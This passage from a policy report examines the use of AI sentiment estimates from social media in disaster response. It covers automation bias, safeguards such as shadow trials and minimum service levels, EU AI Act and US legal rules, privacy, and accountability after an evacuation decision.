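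Local organisations, by contrast, know individual people. A home-care agency may know which clients use oxygen, and a church may know who can't drive. But their staff may have fled, and they may not know a new tenant or someone who avoids official help. Software does little to connect these organisations. Jensen and colleagues found only one AI product that supports coordination among organisations managing volunteers and donations. For now, an emergency agency probably needs a current list of local organisations' phone numbers more than it needs another dashboard.

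### Do people follow AI advice too readily?

A busy manager might treat a prompt to check Town B as proof that the town needs help, or a calm score as proof that it doesn't. No published experiment appears to have tested how emergency managers use sentiment estimates. Studies of other people using other kinds of AI advice have found both too much reliance on it and too little.

In Copenhagen, software alerts about possible cardiac arrests made little difference to how often emergency dispatchers recognised them, even though the software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85 percent of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. Blomberg and colleagues randomly showed its alerts for some calls and hid them for others. Among the 654 confirmed arrests they analysed, all of which the software had detected, dispatchers recognised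 93.1 percent with the alerts and 90.5 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than one in five alerts was correct, so dispatchers may have learned to discount them.

In an online experiment, people followed bad advice more readily when it was worded as a recommendation than when it was worded as a flag (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*). The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts considered eight invented calls about men in mental health crises and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers had deliberately trained a language model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. They presented its output either as a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or as a flag saying that the call carried a risk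 of violence.

Without AI, the participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54 percent higher for African-American men than for white men, and non-experts' odds were 55 percent higher, so medical experience offered little protection. With the biased flags, neither group showed a significant difference.

This is a good reason to write "Town B has few posts; please check" rather than "Send help to Town A", but the evidence that such flags are safer than recommendations is less certain than it first appears. Among clinicians who saw the flags, the odds were 12 percent higher for African-American men, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 65 percent higher. That range includes the 54 percent increase found with recommendations. Non-experts also took little notice of flags from an unbiased model,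 so flags may do less harm partly because people ignore them.

Officials may be most willing to accept advice that fits what they already think. In an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, Zhong and Xu found that participants adopted AI recommendations more readily when the AI's reasoning matched their own, partly because the match gave them a decision they could defend. The study did not measure whether they were right to accept the advice. On the night of the Eaton fire, commanders expected the fire to keep moving east. A sentiment score indicating calm in west Altadena would have fitted that expectation, and they might have accepted it too easily.

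Training may reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public and concluded that the military group was less prone to this bias. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and a fire commander's job differs from a cadet's. US emergency managers at workshops described in *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) were mostly cautious about AI's transparency and bias, though it is easier to be cautious in a workshop than during a large fire.

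Researchers could test this directly. Carnegie Mellon University describes a simulation platform that lets researchers vary an AI agent's recommendations and observe how people rely on that advice in a crisis. A study could show emergency managers the posts from Towns A and B, make the estimate wrong half the time, and record which town gets the buses.

### Safeguards on the screen and off it

A manager needs to see each estimate with its sample size and likely range, for example: "Town B: 40 percent negative, from 12 posts. Likely range 12 to 68 percent. Few posts for the number of people affected." Town A's range is about 42 to 68 percent, so the manager could see that the two ranges overlap. A map that coloured Town A dark red and Town B pale orange would hide most of this information. The ranges account only for chance, so the screen should also warn that the model may miss more negative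 posts in Town B than in Town A.

Ma and colleagues recommend separating observed figures from those based on borrowed posts, showing the number of posts beside each estimate, and marking places with few posts for their population. Sentiment and movement should appear side by side rather than in a single "community condition" score. Negative posts with little movement might mean that people are trapped, information is late, or there isn't much data. Ma and colleagues also suggest letting managers read sample posts, with privacy protections. They have not tested any of these features with emergency staff, and too many warnings on a screen could make an urgent problem harder to notice.

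The screen should also show when the last data arrived. About 78 percent of the products that Jensen and colleagues identified stop working without a continuous connection, and only 10 percent can work fully offline. In Copenhagen, the software missed about a quarter of all calls because it was down. If a dashboard stopped updating at 11 p.m. but still showed a calm score at 2 a.m., a manager could wrongly assume the score was current.

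Some protections should not depend on what the manager sees, such as a minimum level of service for every area, whatever its posts show. If the county reserved 30 seats for each town and divided the other 40 by flagged posts, Town A would get 65 and Town B 35, which is still unequal but much better for B than 13. The minimum should reflect how many people the disaster has affected, or a village would receive as much as a city. Esparza and colleagues describe research that shows why this might matter during recovery. A year after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines, many low-income participants were still in temporary housing without a stable income, while middle-class people who used social media had recovered well. Money probably explains much of that difference, but the researchers also linked it to who had been heard online.

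Reverse audits, which Gong proposed in the University of Waterloo announcement, could then show whether the minimum was high enough. The auditor should start by listing every community in the area the fire threatened, including those with no posts or calls, and then compare the harm, the help that arrived and the checks that staff made in each one. If nobody had called to check on Town B, that would be worth finding out even if the town had escaped harm.

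Before any estimate affects a decision, an agency should run a shadow trial, in which the software produces estimates during real incidents but decision-makers don't see them. Afterwards, the agency should compare the estimates with rescues, requests for transport and other records of need. It should count how many places in trouble the software found before staff did, and how many needless checks it would have caused. It should also report results separately for places with few posts, because good results in twenty towns like A could hide failure in every town like B.

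Starting with ordinary events would produce results sooner. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), officials preparing for emergencies began to trust a crowd simulator once it reproduced how people normally left a stadium after a graduation ceremony, and then became willing to use it to explore unusual scenarios. That is a sensible way to introduce a tool, but officials can come to trust it in situations where it is inaccurate. A sentiment model that works during a routine windstorm may still fail in a fire that destroys a town.

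A shadow trial also can't show what staff will do once they see the estimates. The hidden alerts in Copenhagen worked much like a shadow trial, and they showed that the software could detect cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed. But when dispatchers saw the alerts, they did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests. An agency whose software does well in a shadow trial should therefore show staff its estimates in some randomly chosen incidents and check whether people in places like Town B get help sooner.

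## Law, oversight and accountability

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a law written specifically for sentiment tools in disasters, so an agency could buy one and skip the shadow trial. General rules on AI, discrimination and privacy apply instead. Which ones apply depends mainly on how the agency uses the estimates and who pays for the aid.

### When a tool counts as high-risk in Europe

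The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on a list of high-risk uses, including AI intended to dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them. Developers of these tools must manage risks, test accuracy, and build in event logs and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggests that first response services may include organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuations, so AI used to dispatch evacuation buses could be covered.

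Whether this covers a tool that only informs planners depends on how directly its output tells them where to send people. Four of the Commission's examples come close to the tools discussed here:

| Tool | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to allocate staff, though people decide | High-risk |
| Scans social media for new trending topics, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |
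| Interprets weather data before a probable emergency to help set priorities, which analysts and a commander then confirm | Inside the category, but exempt |
| Shows responders where casualties are, without ranking them | Inside the category, but exempt |

By analogy, a chart of public mood for a press office would fall outside the high-risk category. A tool that recommended sending 87 of 100 bus seats to Town A would be high-risk, even if a manager had to approve the recommendation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement alone does not take a tool out of that category.

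A dashboard that ranks towns by distress but recommends nothing is harder to classify. It would probably be high-risk if the vendor intended it to guide dispatch, because ranking towns during a fire sets priorities. The vendor could argue that the ranking is only preparatory, but the exempt weather tool works before an emergency, and the exempt casualty tool does not rank anyone. The case for exemption is stronger for a prompt to phone Town B because the town has few posts.

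The Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose. A vendor could sell a product for "community insight" and leave an agency to use it to decide where to send crews. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties, so a small fire service could acquire obligations it did not expect.

The exemption has limits too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires developers to register exempt tools in an EU database and document why they consider them exempt. AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator, adds that a listed tool that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A figure for a whole town probably doesn't profile anyone, but an analyst who guessed each user's age to reweight the posts might be profiling people.

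These answers are provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission presented the draft in May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable for adopting it.

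The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Tools already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A fire service that started using a tool in November 2027 and left it unchanged could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties applied.

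Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management.

### Emotion in a text and emotion in a voice

The AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, but only when a system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It bans most such systems in workplaces and schools and lists others as high-risk. Sentiment analysis of written posts therefore appears to fall outside both the ban and the high-risk category. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, lists inferring emotions from written text among the examples that the ban does not cover.

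One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system analyses faces and voices at a concert, then prompts organisers to send more security staff to the part of the stadium where the mood is turning aggressive. A tool that sent police to a neighbourhood because its posts sounded angry would do much the same thing, but it would not count as emotion recognition because it analyses text. It could still be high-risk under the dispatch rule. If the tool also scored the tone of voice in residents' videos, both the dispatch and emotion-recognition rules could apply.

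One reason to treat biometric data more strictly than text is that it can reveal a person's identity and is hard to change. But the errors that matter most for Town B, missing posts and missed distress, occur just as easily with text.

### Disaster aid and discrimination in the United States

American law focuses more on how agencies distribute help than on the software they use. The Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that relief is equitable and impartial. The U.S. Code's *Nondiscrimination in disaster assistance* prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, age, disability, English proficiency or economic status. Congress enacted the provision in 1970, after Hurricane Camille. John Philo, a lawyer quoted in the Sugar Law Center's *FEMA flood program could violate civil rights law*, called the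 provision's protection of poor people unusual among nondiscrimination clauses.

The Stafford Act's reference to English proficiency is especially relevant to a model that misses distress in Spanish posts. In March 2025, a presidential order revoked an older order on language access in federal programmes, but it could not change the Act, which only Congress can amend.

The provision prohibits discrimination without defining it, so it is less clear whether it covers unintended unequal results. A county that deliberately ignored Spanish posts would clearly risk violating it, but one that bought a model without knowing that it handled Spanish badly could argue that it had applied the same rule to everyone.

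Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Federal agencies' Title VI regulations have traditionally also covered disparate impact, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules, which left enforcement to the agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give that enforcement low priority and to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations that December. Homeland Security has separate regulations for its grants, including FEMA's, so a county should check the current wording of those regulations.

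State law may offer more protection. California's Government Code section 11135 prohibits discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations cover discriminatory effects as well as intent. That could matter to residents of places like west Altadena, where the state attorney general is examining disparate impact. California also requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems used by state agencies, but this requirement doesn't cover counties, which make most evacuation decisions.

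The federal policy closest to the EU's approach is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must then test the tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. If FEMA sent rescue teams mainly because of a sentiment estimate, the policy would very likely apply. If the estimate were one of ten figures on a screen, FEMA could argue that it was not a principal basis for the decision.

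The rules bind different organisations:

| Rule | FEMA | County | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | Yes | Yes, when it distributes or receives aid under the Act | Only if it does the same |
| Title VI | No, but FEMA enforces it for its grants | Yes, in programmes with federal funding | Usually not, if it only sells software |
| M-25-21 | Yes | No | Indirectly, through federal contracts |
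| California section 11135 | No | Yes, in programmes with state funding | Possibly, if state money pays it |

The Stafford Act applies to counties through a condition, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 5151*, that governmental bodies and other organisations must follow the nondiscrimination regulations to distribute or receive assistance. A FEMA civil-rights policy likewise covers programmes the agency runs or funds. A county using only its own engines and money on the first night of a fire is less clearly covered. For a vendor, the contract may matter more than any of these laws, so a county should write testing and record-keeping requirements into it before buying.

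### Who else reads the posts

American law gives people little protection against officials reading their public posts, but it places more limits on federal agencies that keep records about named people. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars these agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as by criticising the government. A federal agency that stored the post "The governor let this town burn" under its author's name, with the label "negative", could have a legal problem. Storing only the town's total would avoid it. The Act has an exception for authorised law-enforcement activity, and it does not bind counties.

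Kraft and Usbeck argue that public access to a post does not replace its author's consent. They cite a system that mapped the 2015 floods in Chennai, India, by extracting coordinates from the places people mentioned in posts. Those people had posted to alert others and may not have agreed to that kind of processing. Consent is also hard to withdraw, because researchers copy collections of posts and train models on them. Even when a post is quoted without a name, a reader can use a search engine to find its author.

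Requiring consent from everyone is impractical during a flood, because people waiting for rescue may be unable to give it. EU data-protection law also permits some processing without consent, to protect someone's life or to carry out a public task. Rescue teams need a family's address for only a few hours, and agencies don't need it at all to estimate sentiment, so they can handle pleas for rescue separately and remove names from all other posts.

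Reuse of the data is probably the greater danger. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union in California published records showing that Geofeedia, a company that mapped social media posts, had marketed its service to police as a way to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off its access to their data. If a county maps angry posts during a fire, police could later use the map to monitor protests against the county's response.

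This concern is greater with immigration enforcement, because FEMA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement belong to the same department. FEMA's standard declaration form for disaster aid has required applicants to acknowledge that the department may share their information internally, including with immigration officers. Someone who knows this might reasonably avoid posting an address, even during a flood.

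No study appears to have measured how many people stay silent in a disaster for this reason, but their silence can change an estimate. If four of the frightened residents who wrote Town B's negative posts had stayed silent, leaving 4 negative posts and 4 positive ones, the town's net sentiment would rise from −0.33 to zero, and it would look calmer even though its residents were no less afraid.

A written ban on using disaster data for policing or immigration enforcement would help, particularly if the agency announced it in the languages residents speak. But a court order or new leadership could override the ban. Deleting names and exact locations early is safer, because the agency can't hand over data it has deleted.

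### Why did help reach Town B late?

Suppose a county sends its only spare crew to Town A at 10:10 p.m., ten minutes after a dashboard showed that 55 percent of posts there were negative, compared with 40 percent in Town B. A crew reaches Town B two hours later. A resident wants to know whether the sentiment estimates caused the delay.

She would first have to learn that the estimate existed, and nothing she saw that night would have told her. If the county had published a list of its AI tools, she could ask for the relevant records under the state's public records law. The county might withhold some to protect other people's privacy, and the vendor might claim that its method is a trade secret. A state auditor or attorney general could usually get further. Either would need answers to several questions:

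| Question | Record that would answer it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| What did the manager see at 10 p.m.? | A saved copy of the screen, with the number of posts | Many dashboards show only current figures |
| Was the estimate wrong? | The posts and the model's labels | The vendor has deleted them or changed the model |
| Did it affect the decision? | The manager's reason, noted at the time | Nobody wrote one down |
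| Did anyone check on Town B? | Phone and radio logs | A personal phone leaves no county record |

Reviewers of the Los Angeles fires could reconstruct much of the night because dispatch and alert systems record times automatically. A dashboard doesn't record when someone looks at it unless it is designed to.

The auditor could use the records to have people relabel the posts. They might find that the model had missed many of Town B's negative posts and that the true share of negative posts was the same in both towns. That would show that the estimate was wrong, but not that it delayed the crew. If the manager had noted "fire closer to Town A", the crew might have gone there anyway. If the note said "A more distressed", the estimate would be the likely cause of the delay.

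Keeping posts for an audit conflicts with deleting them for privacy. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to keep the labels, times and post counts, seal a small sample of the text for an independent auditor, and destroy that sample after a fixed period.

Responsibility is divided even when the facts are clear. The manager chose where to send the crew, the county chose the tool and decided whether to test it, and the vendor may have promised a level of accuracy that it never measured in places like Town B. Each could blame the others, but a county can prevent some of this by making one official accountable for the tool and requiring the vendor to report every change to the model.

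Town B's residents would be unlikely to get compensation. The Stafford Act shields the federal government from claims over discretionary decisions in disaster relief, and California's Emergency Services Act gives state and local agencies similar protection. There is good reason for this, since commanders might hesitate if they feared a lawsuit over where they sent each fire engine. But residents would have to rely mostly on investigations, publicity and elections to hold agencies accountable.

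Residents might do better to challenge the county's plan before the next fire. In 2011, a federal court ruled that Los Angeles had violated disability law because its emergency plans did not adequately provide for disabled residents. The plaintiffs did not have to show that a particular decision had delayed a rescue.

Under the EU's amended AI Act, bodies that enforce equality law can request documents about an AI tool through the tool's supervising authority. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. This right may be of little use to residents of Town B, because they may not count as the subjects of a decision to send a bus to another town.

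### What an agency should publish

The resident's search would be much easier if the county had published a page about the tool beforehand. The page should start with the tool's purpose and what staff must not use it for: "We use this to decide which towns to phone, not to assign crews." It should then give the number of usable posts per 1,000 affected people in each community, so that residents of Town B can see how little the county hears from them.

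Error rates should be reported separately for each main language and type of community, along with the number of posts used to calculate each rate. Measuring these rates may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows developers and users of AI to process such data to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough, provided that they protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require users to look for bias.

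After each major incident, the county should report how often managers followed the estimate, how often they overrode it, and what happened in both cases. It should scrutinize a tool that managers never override as closely as one they always ignore. It should also publish links to outside audits and list what it changed as a result. Kraft and Usbeck recommend two standard documents that could supply much of this information: a datasheet describing where the data came from, and a model card giving a model's intended use, test results and limitations.

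Some details should stay private. If a town produced only 12 posts, a breakdown by age and language could identify the people who wrote them. Publishing the exact score that triggers a check would also let people work out how many fake posts to write. The county could give such details to an auditor and publish only the auditor's findings.

One objection to assessment requirements is that small offices have no time for them. An emergency manager who works alone should not be filling in forms during a wildfire. Rules that demanded a full assessment before any use of AI estimates could also push offices towards doing nothing or letting staff use a chatbot on their own phones without telling anyone.

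Most of the work, however, falls before or after the emergency. During the emergency, software can save the screens and times automatically, and a manager can record a reason in five words. Checking a model's sensitivity requires about 170 labelled posts. At 20 seconds each, labelling them takes one person just under an hour, or about two hours of staff time if a second person labels them independently. With two labellers, ten communities would take about 20 hours of staff time. That is a burden for one employee but a small one for a state agency that tests the same product for every county.

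The duties can also depend on how an office uses the posts. An office that reads them to decide whom to phone could publish a paragraph about the practice and keep a simple log. An office of any size should have to show its error rates before estimates influence where crews go, because a wrong decision harms residents of a small county as much as those of a large one. If neither the office nor its state can afford that testing, the office can still use the posts to decide whom to phone.
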